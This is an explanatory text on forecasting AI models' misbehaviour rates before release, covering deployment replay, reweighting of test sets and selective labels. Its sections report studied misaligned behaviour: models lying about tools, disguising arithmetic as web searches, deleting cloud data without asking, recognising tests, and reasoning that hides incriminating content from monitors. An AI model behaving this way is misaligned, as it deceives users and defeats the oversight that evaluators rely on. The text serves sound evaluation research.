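Q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible, so they mix some of the original distribution back in, which also stops any weight from becoming enormous. Unlike the bank, they could run every variant and check where the failures were. In a log of real conversations, a type of failure that nobody has thought of will probably be in the stratum labelled low-risk, and the 3/n rule limits how confidently a team can say it is absent.

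## Replaying past user conversations with a new model

A sample from the deployment log shows how the current model behaves, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no log for it. The developer can instead take old conversations and have the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this Deployment Simulation and checked its forecasts against what happened after release.

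### How the replay works

A prefix is the part of a conversation that precedes the response being evaluated. The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model, Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model, X, writes the next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
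3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list of categories and fixes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader with the same instructions labels real conversations with X, and the developer compares the two rates.

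Fixing the instructions matters because otherwise a difference between forecast and outcome could come from the grader. For one category, the forecast is

r(X → Y) = average, over prefixes from Y's deployment, of the chance that X's next response is flagged

The estimand is r(X), the rate in X's own deployment. The replay rate can differ from r(X) because people may ask X for different things than they asked Y, which is covariate shift. It can also differ because X may respond differently to the same prefix in the replay than in the real product. This is similar to concept shift, and changing the mix of prefixes won't remove it.

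### Forecasts and outcomes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The sampling frame excluded some traffic, such as enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover it. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of deception. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

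The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other was to assume that the previous model's rates would persist.

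Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate in one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). The replay was clearly better, but all five cases that only it got right were in two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. In the three extremism cases, neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe response in the Challenging Prompts test, so the test predicted no change.

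Before a release, a developer can see which changes the replay predicts but can't know which rates will actually change by that much. According to the published rates for the same nine categories, the replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The direction was right in ten of them, and in seven the real change was also that large.

The replay also produces forecasts of the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5 if the true rate is 10. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged responses per 100,000.

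| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the replay's prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. In the other three rows it was further off, and the predicted change was a fall when the rate actually rose.

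To compare the methods over all 20 categories, the team scored each forecast p against the K flagged responses among N:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The replay had the lower (better) loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than the previous rates' average. The test for an advantage gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the sign of each category's difference were random, the average difference would be at least this favorable to the replay 66% of the time. Common categories dominate this average. The replay's much lower loss on lying about tools almost exactly offsets its higher loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

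An earlier version of this test was more favorable to the replay, with p = 0.20, because the team had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This error made the previous-rate forecast look much worse than it was. Against Challenging Prompts, the replay had the lower loss in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047. The team also corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and does not treat the result as confirmatory.

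The replay predicted the new rates better than the previous rates did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Part of this pattern follows from how the categories are grouped, because a forecast of no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group and by less than that in every category in the second. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. But such a forecast can never warn a developer of a change, which is what they most need to know about before a release.

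### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could also replay it on prefixes from its own deployment. The prefixes then match the target, so any difference between the replayed rate and the production rate must come from the replay environment (apart from random error). The difference between the two replays, one on GPT-5.2's prefixes and one on GPT-5.4's, shows the effect of the prefixes. Written as ratios, the two parts multiply to give the full error:

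r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first bracket is the part due to the environment, and the second is the part due to the prefixes. They can cancel out by luck. For example, if the environment hides half the failures and the old prefixes double the number of failures, the forecast is exactly right.

The environment caused the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because developers can improve their replay software but can't control what users will ask. But the result comes from one pair of similar models, released a few months apart.

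The worst case was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, below GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The prefixes account for at most a factor of 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that most of its environment error arose because the replay did not use the same software that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem it says it has since fixed.

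A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports this test for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. To forecast changes, OpenAI compares the new model's replay with the old model's replay instead of the old model's production rate, so that distortions common to both replays cancel out.

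Suppose the bank's old assistant fails in 10% of real conversations but only 5% of replayed ones, because the replay leaves out a slow payments database that causes half the failures. The new assistant fails in 4% of replayed conversations. Comparing this with the old assistant's 10% in real conversations suggests that the failure rate will fall by more than half, while comparing it with the old assistant's 5% in replay suggests that the rate will fall by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. The second forecast is right if the replay leaves out half of both assistants' failures, and wrong if the new assistant uses the database more than the old one did.

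Privacy measures can alter the environment too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a higher simulated rate of fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations led to false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. If so, comparing the two replays would not cancel the error. The GPT-5.5 forecasts were also never fairly checked against production rates, because by the time of the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI had changed its replay software too much for the two to be comparable.

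### Tests that models recognize

Models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable the replay was by showing complete GPT-5.2 trajectories (the conversation or agent run, including the model's responses) to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real traffic or an evaluation. It classified these shares as evaluations:

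| Source of the trajectories | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% |
| Traditional evaluations, by group | 98.9% to 100% |

The traditional group included public coding and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for deception. The classifier mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it misclassified as tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

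Source and target conversations can differ in how often the model takes them for tests, just as they can differ in their mix of topics. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it takes 5.4% of deployed conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.946 × 1%, or about 0.95%, of deployed conversations. In an evaluation where it recognizes 99% of the conversations as tests, the rate is 0.01%, almost 95 times too low. Giving more weight to the unrecognized cases could correct this in principle, but the evaluation contains very few of them, and none in some groups. If the evaluators don't record whether the model recognized each test, the problem looks like concept shift.

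A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. Such statements appeared in 0.007% of replayed conversations, 0.018% of production conversations, and between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in the two groups of alignment tests. The replay is also much closer to production than the alignment tests are on this measure, although a model could recognize a test without writing that down.

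### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is harder for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests to other systems. Those systems have usually changed since the original run, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

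With no further help, the simulator's invented responses were unconvincing. When a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a run with a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the endings apart. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic also produced rates of misaligned behavior similar to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the forecasts can be accurate.

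A score near 50% depends on how good the judge is. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, simulated runs won about 42% of the time, although the models under test had also changed. The original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different path, so the replay is likely to be least realistic where the two models differ most. The sample contains only runs whose code the team could fully restore, and the excluded runs may have different risks.

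OpenAI has used these replays in release decisions. The replay predicted more severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the next model, Astra, with Sol on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) as severe and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

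However, Astra seems to have noticed the replay more often than Sol. Its chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original runs, so the difference between the replayed and original rates could come from the replay, the models, or both. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model wrote that it suspected an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that suspicion explains the improvement, but the check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

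### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35.

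That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. WildChat users were volunteers, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, while 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replay at a rate similar to that in production. Replaying conversations that long predate a new model can therefore reveal its misbehavior.

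WildChat is less useful for choosing between similar models. Predictions based on it of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors were much larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll attribute these larger errors to how little agentic work WildChat contains.

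Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behavior in the three GPT-5-series models rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model was uncertain.

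All these checks used OpenAI models, and WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, but they had no production rates from the other companies to compare with. WildChat may predict the behavior of those companies' models less well.

### Failures that replay can miss

The replay regenerates only one response, and the old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. In deployment, the new model would have written those replies, which would have affected what the user said next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though these experiments were preliminary. Their comparison of GPT-5.2's prefixes with GPT-5.4's is also somewhat reassuring, because the GPT-5.4 prefixes contain that model's own earlier replies and the error was still at most a factor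 of about 2.5.

Accurate forecasts also don't show that the grader is accurate. If it misses half of all lies, a model that lies in 20 of every 100,000 responses will have a forecast and a measured production rate of about 10, so the two will agree even though both are wrong. Several categories depend on the chain of thought to reveal what the model intended, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. A new model whose reasoning reveals less could seem more honest in the replay, and the check after release would repeat the mistake.

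Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. The team's check for new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 production conversations and found none. The team assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A failure is nearly certain to appear that often only if it occurs about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, or once in 35,000 responses. In a product that gives ten million responses a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 300 times a day. The assumption about the audit is also optimistic, since the evidence for it is one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking. Sampling risky conversations more heavily would help detect rare failures when we know which kinds of conversations are likely to produce them.

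New uses are a harder problem. If the bank's next assistant can transfer money, the old log may contain few requests for transfers, because customers knew that the old assistant couldn't make them. The requests it does contain may end in a refusal and a phone number, without the follow-up questions that a working transfer would bring. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-5-series results don't show how well the method works after a change like this. Replaying more of the old log would not help, so the bank would have to write transfer conversations itself or collect them in a limited trial.

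## Reweighting an existing test set to match deployment

A replay produces new outputs that somebody has to grade. Often a team already has a graded test set whose main fault is the wrong mix of inputs, like the bank's set, where 80% of the questions are about accounts. Weighting can correct the mix using the existing labels and an unlabelled sample of deployment inputs.

### Checking whether the inputs differ

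The simplest check is to sort both sets into strata and compare each stratum's share in one with its share in the other. This would reveal the bank's excess of account questions but miss any difference within a stratum, such as too few large disputes in the test set.

A classifier can find differences between test and deployment inputs that nobody thought to list. The team mixes equal numbers of each, trains a classifier to tell which set an input came from, and measures its accuracy on held-out inputs. A classifier that uses only the topic would label account questions "test" and disputes "deployment". It would be right for 80% of the test inputs and 50% of the deployment inputs, or 65% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.

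A classifier can tell the test set from customer inputs using differences that don't affect the assistant, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the score is wrong. If the test writers always end with a question mark and customers rarely do, the classifier could separate the sets almost perfectly, even if punctuation has no effect on the assistant. In the RealSWE experiment on coding agents, casual wording alone made little difference to success. A weak classifier or a small sample can also miss real differences, so accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the sets match.

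The third check uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each text so that similar texts get similar numbers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared sets of English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, an embedding-based measure. A MAUVE score near 0 means the two sets differ greatly. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between regions such as California and Tokyo.

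They also fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one period, region or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models fine-tuned on prompts from the group used for testing. This is good evidence that the differences matter for training, but it doesn't show how far a fixed model's score would move, which the bank needs to know.

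For a fixed model, the change in the score is

sum over strata of (target share − source share) × success rate

For the bank this is (0.5 − 0.8) × 90% + (0.5 − 0.2) × 60% = −9 points. A difference between the sets matters only if success varies with it, so the same shift in topics would have no effect if the assistant resolved both kinds of question equally often.

None of the three checks uses outcomes, so none can detect concept shift. They would give the same results before and after the bank tightened its refund rules. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also cautions that if one set of estimated weights fails to correct a score, this does not by itself show concept shift, because the weights may be wrong.

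### The weighted mean

Let p(x) be the share of input x in the source, q(x) its share in the target, and m(x) its expected outcome, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Then

target mean = sum of q(x) × m(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × m(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each outcome multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With n graded cases, the estimate is

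(1/n) × sum of wᵢYᵢ

The bank's weights are 0.625 for account questions and 2.5 for disputes. The 720 successes on account questions therefore count as 450, and the 120 successes on disputes count as 300. The weighted success rate is 750/1,000 = 75%, compared with a raw rate of 84%.

The self-normalized form divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

(sum of wᵢYᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

In this test set the weights add up to 1,000, so the two forms agree. They differ when the sample's mix varies by chance. Suppose the team draws 1,000 questions from a pool with 80% account questions and happens to get 820 account questions, with the usual success rates. The plain form gives (738 × 0.625 + 108 × 2.5)/1,000 = 73.1%. The self-normalized form divides by the sum of the weights, 962.5, and gives 76.0%. This form, which Pinterest's prevalence estimate also uses, is slightly biased in small samples,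 but it always gives a success rate between 0% and 100% and works when the team knows the weights only up to a constant factor.

When the inputs fall into a few strata, post-stratification is simpler. It applies the stratified sampling formula to a sample the team has already drawn, weighting each stratum's success rate by its target share. This gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% even in the sample with 820 account questions, because it uses the counts the team actually drew. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes much the same method for public benchmarks. For MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects, it suggests weighting each subject by its share of use in deployment and also publishing results for the worst tenth of subjects.

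Estimating the target shares adds some error. If the bank sorts 400 random conversations by topic, the standard error of the dispute share is 2.5 points. Each point of error in that share moves the overall score by 0.3 points, because the two success rates differ by 30 points. The standard error of the score therefore rises only from 1.8 to about 2.0 points. Sorting conversations by topic is usually much cheaper than grading them, so estimating the shares this way is worthwhile.

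### What the weighted sample is worth

Kish's formula for the effective sample size, (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²), measures the precision lost to unequal weights. For the bank, the sum of squared weights is 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted examples. The formula is equivalent to n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, here 0.75.

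The formula uses only the weights, so a team can compute it before grading anything. Here it slightly overstates the precision, because the bank's disputes carry the large weights and are less predictable than account questions. The estimate is actually as precise as one from about 570 conversations drawn uniformly from deployment.

As in two-phase sampling, cheap automatic grades can win back some precision. Zhang and colleagues derive a deployment-weighted version of their correction:

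weighted mean of expert labels − β × (weighted mean of cheap grades in the labelled subset − weighted mean of cheap grades in the whole set)

The coefficient β determines how strongly the formula corrects for chance differences between the labelled subset and the whole set. With n labelled cases out of M, the variance in large samples is

(V/n) × [1 − (1 − n/M)R²]

Here V is the variance of wᵢ(Yᵢ − target mean), and R² is the share of V that the weighted cheap grades explain. Suppose experts label a random 200 of the bank's 1,000 test cases. The standard error is 4.3 points without the cheap grades and 3.3 points with them if R² is 0.5. Disputes are a fifth of the cases but account for 90% of V, so a grader that is accurate only on account questions would hardly reduce the standard error.

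Zhang and colleagues present this score as a theoretical extension and did not test it. Their experiments, on eight benchmarks and three models, estimated accuracy at each value of a feature such as difficulty or question length. Adding cheap grades to the labels cut the average squared error of these estimates by a factor of 5.5. That is encouraging, but the experiments used no deployment data, and the formula assumes the team already knows the weights.

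### Estimating weights for text

Two customers rarely type exactly the same question, so a team can't count how often each text occurs in the two sets. It has to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from a model. The same classifier that detects a shift can do this. If c(x) is the estimated probability that x came from deployment, then

w(x) = (number of test inputs / number of deployment inputs) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

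Suppose the bank trains a classifier to distinguish its 1,000 test questions from all 10,000 logged conversations. Disputes appear 200 times in the test set and 5,000 times in the log, so the odds that a dispute came from deployment are 25 to 1. Multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives the same weight as before, 2.5.

With real text, the odds are much less stable. When c(x) rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the odds rise from 49 to 99, so a one-point error in the probability can double the weight. If the classifier relies on an irrelevant difference, such as question marks, it gives huge weights to the few test questions without one, whatever their topic. The team should check the weighted test set against features it knows are important. If disputes don't make up about half of the weighted set, the weights are wrong.

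The alternative is to model the density of each set's embeddings separately and use the ratio of the two densities as weights. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for coding benchmarks in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, fitting a neural network to each benchmark's prompts and capping extreme weights. They used the CodeLlama models' results on one set of coding tasks to predict the average score on another. The score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.011.

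Replacing the neural networks with Gaussian mixtures, a standard statistical model of density, gave an average error of about 0.3. The prompts, embeddings and scores were the same, so the change of density model alone turned an excellent forecast into a useless one.

It is also unclear how much error there was to correct. Weights from linear regression had an average error of 0.017, and their errors in one direction were equal in size and opposite in sign to those in the other. Carrying over the unweighted average would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the unweighted average was already within 0.017 on average, and the best weights removed only about a third of that error.

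Reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions makes the weights more stable, but it can discard information relevant to how the assistant performs. When each text is represented by a thousand numbers, almost every deployment input looks different from every test input. Reducing these to two numbers makes the sets overlap well, but small and large disputes may then look identical. If the assistant handles them differently, weighting on those two numbers leaves an error that nobody can detect from the weights.

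### Kinds of case that the test set lacks

Weighting can't make up for a test set with no disputes, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the gap. Every account question has a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The self-normalized score is 90%, and because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is the maximum, 1,000.

The average weight does reveal the problem. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5 because the test set covers only half of deployment. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this, so a team should check the average before dividing.

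*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) looks for target cases that the source data doesn't cover. It compares each target case's distance to the nearest source case with its distance to the nearest other target case. A ratio of the first distance to the second near 1 suggests good coverage. The ratio was 0.98 in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and above 5.7 in data from RewardBench 2, a collection of model responses with human preferences. However, the distance to the nearest source case was similar in both. The ratios differed mostly because the RewardBench target cases were very close to each other, so near-duplicates can inflate the ratio. It would also help to read the target cases that are farthest from any source case.

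Smoothed weights can give a high effective sample size even when coverage is poor. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reweighted one model's responses to 4,961 prompts to estimate the scores of four other configurations. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the data for three of the four. After smoothing, it was above 80% for all four. Yet the resulting estimates put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

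Part of the cause was unreliable computed probabilities for the responses. Even for a copy of the original model, the raw effective sample size was 26%, when it should have been close to 100%. The other part was poor coverage. For the three configurations that differed from the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the range typical of the new configuration. Generating fresh responses and grading them with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly. This experiment reweighted responses, which are harder to match than prompts, so its error rates don't carry over to the bank, but the caution about effective sample size still applies.

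### Weights based on distance

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, avoids density ratios. They designed it for a team that has human labels for an old model's responses and wants to score a new model on the same kind of prompts. The method embeds each prompt together with its response. It then chooses weights for the labelled cases, adding up to one, that minimize

sum over i and j of Γᵢⱼ × distance between labelled case i and target case j

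where Γᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from i to j, and each of the N target cases must receive 1/N. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. Here the labelled cases may take any weights, so the solution is simply to match each target case to its nearest labelled case, although the researchers' software smooths the matches somewhat. A labelled case that is nearest to 30 of 1,000 target cases gets a weight of 0.03.

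Under this rule, no single weight can become extremely large. The method uses the weights to correct an automatic judge's average instead of averaging the human labels directly, so it relies on the judge making similar errors on nearby cases rather than on exact overlap.

Xiang and colleagues first tested it on simulated data in which they could control the shift. The table gives the average absolute error over 200 repetitions, with 1,000 labelled cases. The true mean starts at about 2 and rises by about 2 with each step.

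| Size of shift | No reweighting | Density-ratio weights | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 4.6 |

Without reweighting, the estimate misses the whole shift. Density-ratio weights help at first, but from the second step on they do worse than no weights. By the fourth step, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and so is the estimate. OTROPE does best throughout, though it misses about half of the shift at the third step and more at the fourth. It also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers gave it the two dimensions that determined the outcome, and nobody knows those dimensions for real text.

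A test on Chatbot Arena used labels for Koala-13B, an early open model, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 over a group of weak opponents. The true figure was 75.5%. OTROPE, using a majority vote of five small judges, was off by 2.9 points on average. Correcting the judges without weights gave an error of 12.4 points, and weighting the human labels by classifier odds gave an error of 41.4 points. On RewardBench 2, OTROPE's average errors were 6.6 and 8.8 points for two targets, and its errors varied widely between repetitions.

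Much of the improvement came from the judges. In one of the RewardBench comparisons, applying the distance-based transport weights directly to the human labels, without the judges, gave an error of 25.8 points, barely better than the 26.3 points from classifier odds.

The results also depend on the embedding. Replacing it with simple word counts raised the GPT-4 error from 2.9 to 11.4 points with the majority vote, but lowered it from 4.9 to 1.3 with a different way of combining the judges. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, reducing the embedding from 128 to 64 dimensions raised the error from 1.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers could see which settings worked because they had the true answers, but a team without target labels would have to guess.

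### Choosing a remedy

Suppose the bank's test set has 990 account questions and only 10 disputes. The overlap condition barely holds, and each dispute needs a weight of 50. The table compares the team's options, assuming a true success rate of 75%.

| Approach | Expected score | Bias | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 89.7% | +14.7 points | 1.0 points | 1,000 |
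| Weights clipped at 5 | 87.3% | +12.3 points | 1.7 points | 602 |
| Weights clipped at 20 | 81.4% | +6.4 points | 4.5 points | 115 |
| Full weights | 75% | none | 7.8 points | 40 |
| Account questions only | 90% | none, for half of deployment | 1.0 points | 990 |
| Full weights, 190 more disputes | 75% | none | 1.8 points | 666 |

**Clipping** caps the largest weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. It doesn't always reduce the total error. With a cap of 20, bias and random error together come to √(6.4² + 4.5²) ≈ 7.8 points, the same as with full weights. A confidence interval includes the random error but not the bias, so the clipped score looks more trustworthy than it is. A team that clips should report the score under several caps. If the score falls steadily as the cap rises, as it does here, the result is determined by the choice of cap.

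**Coarser strata** avoid empty or tiny groups, but merging groups assumes that their cases are equally hard. In the earlier example, the success rate is 80% on small disputes and 40% on large ones, and three-quarters of deployed disputes are large. If all ten test disputes are small, the team has no score for large ones. Merging the two groups then gives estimates of 80% for disputes and 85% overall, but the true overall rate is 70%, and the weights don't reveal the error.

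**Narrowing the claim** adds no bias or variance, but it leaves part of the question unanswered. "The assistant resolves 90% of account questions, which are half of its conversations" is precise and correct. This is often the most honest result a team can report when it can't collect more data, as long as nobody later quotes the 90% without the rest of the sentence.

Leaving the data unweighted can also be right when the shift has no effect on the outcome. In another simulation by Xiang and colleagues, the spread of the responses doubled but their average stayed the same. The error was 0.12 without weights and 2.16 with density-ratio weights, because there was no bias to remove and the weights added noise.

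**Collecting new cases** is the only remedy in the table that gives a precise score for the whole of deployment. It needs fewer labels than one might expect, because the bank already has plenty of account questions and can use all 190 new labels on disputes drawn at random from the log. Shi and colleagues likewise recommend making the source set more varied when the weights become extreme. Unlike weighting, new labels can also reveal that the old scores no longer apply to deployment. If the assistant's success rate on the new disputes differs from its rate on comparable old ones by more than chance would explain, the team should stop using the old scores.

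## Labels and feedback that exist for only some cases

Reweighting a test set works when every case in it has a label. In a log of real conversations, most cases have no label, and whether a case gets one usually depends on someone's choice.

### Who decides that a case gets a label

| Who decides | Which way the score moves | What the log should record |
|---|---|---|
| Users, by choosing to rate | Down if dissatisfied users rate more readily, up if satisfied users do | Whether and when the product asked for a rating, and a sign of the outcome that exists for every conversation, such as a repeated question |
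| Annotators, by skipping sensitive items | Up if the assistant does worse on those items | Every item assigned to each annotator, with a reason for each skip |
| Researchers, by excluding raters who fail attention checks | Away from 50% if those raters answered at random, otherwise towards the remaining raters' views | The excluded ratings and the results of the checks |
| An earlier decision-maker, such as a loan officer | Defaults look too rare if the refused applicants were riskier | Every application, including refused ones, with the decision and the information behind it |

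Annotators at the bank might skip conversations in which a customer in debt mentions suicide. Suppose there are 100 such conversations in a sample of 1,000, and the assistant handles half of them well, compared with 80% of the rest. It then handles 77% of the whole sample well. If annotators skip 50 of the 100 at random, the measured rate rises only to about 78.4%. But if they skip the 50 that went badly, it rises to 81.1%, and the assistant appears to handle every conversation about suicide well.

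Excluding raters who fail attention checks can remove bias or add it. If a tenth of the ratings are coin flips, an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time scores 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%, and excluding those ratings restores the 75%. Suppose instead that raters fail the checks because they are tired from reading long conversations, which make up a tenth of the sample and succeed only half the time. Excluding their ratings then raises the score from 75% to 77.8%. A team that keeps the excluded ratings can compute the score both ways and see which conversations lose their labels.

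### Outcomes hidden by earlier decisions

Ulichney and Coston note that selective labels occur in hiring and medical testing as well as in bail and lending. Suppose a bank tests an AI lending system on 1,000 past applicants, all of whom the system would approve. Of the 600 with a steady income, 10% would default, and of the 400 with an irregular income, 40% would default, so the system's true default rate is 22%.

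The bank's loan officers approved 540 applicants from the first group but only 80 from the second. If their choices within each group had nothing to do with risk, the records contain 54 + 32 = 86 defaults among 620 borrowers, or 13.9%. Dividing each group's defaults by its chance of approval gives 54/0.9 + 32/0.2 = 220 defaults per 1,000 applicants, the correct rate of 22%.

Weighting can give the wrong estimate if the officers relied on something they didn't record. Perhaps they approved the more promising applicants with irregular incomes, of whom only 30% defaulted. The weighted estimate is then 18%, and nothing in the records shows that it is too low. Lenders sometimes use "reject inference", in which a model fitted to approved applicants predicts the outcomes of refused ones. Here it would make the same mistake by assigning the 30% rate to everyone with an irregular income. *Characterizing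 Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the data can't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions about the selection.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when every factor behind the decisions is recorded. One reason is that experts may all make the same decision. If every loan officer refuses applicants with irregular incomes, the overlap condition fails. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing labels. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but a lender can't assume they are if it adopts an AI system to find good borrowers its officers overlook.

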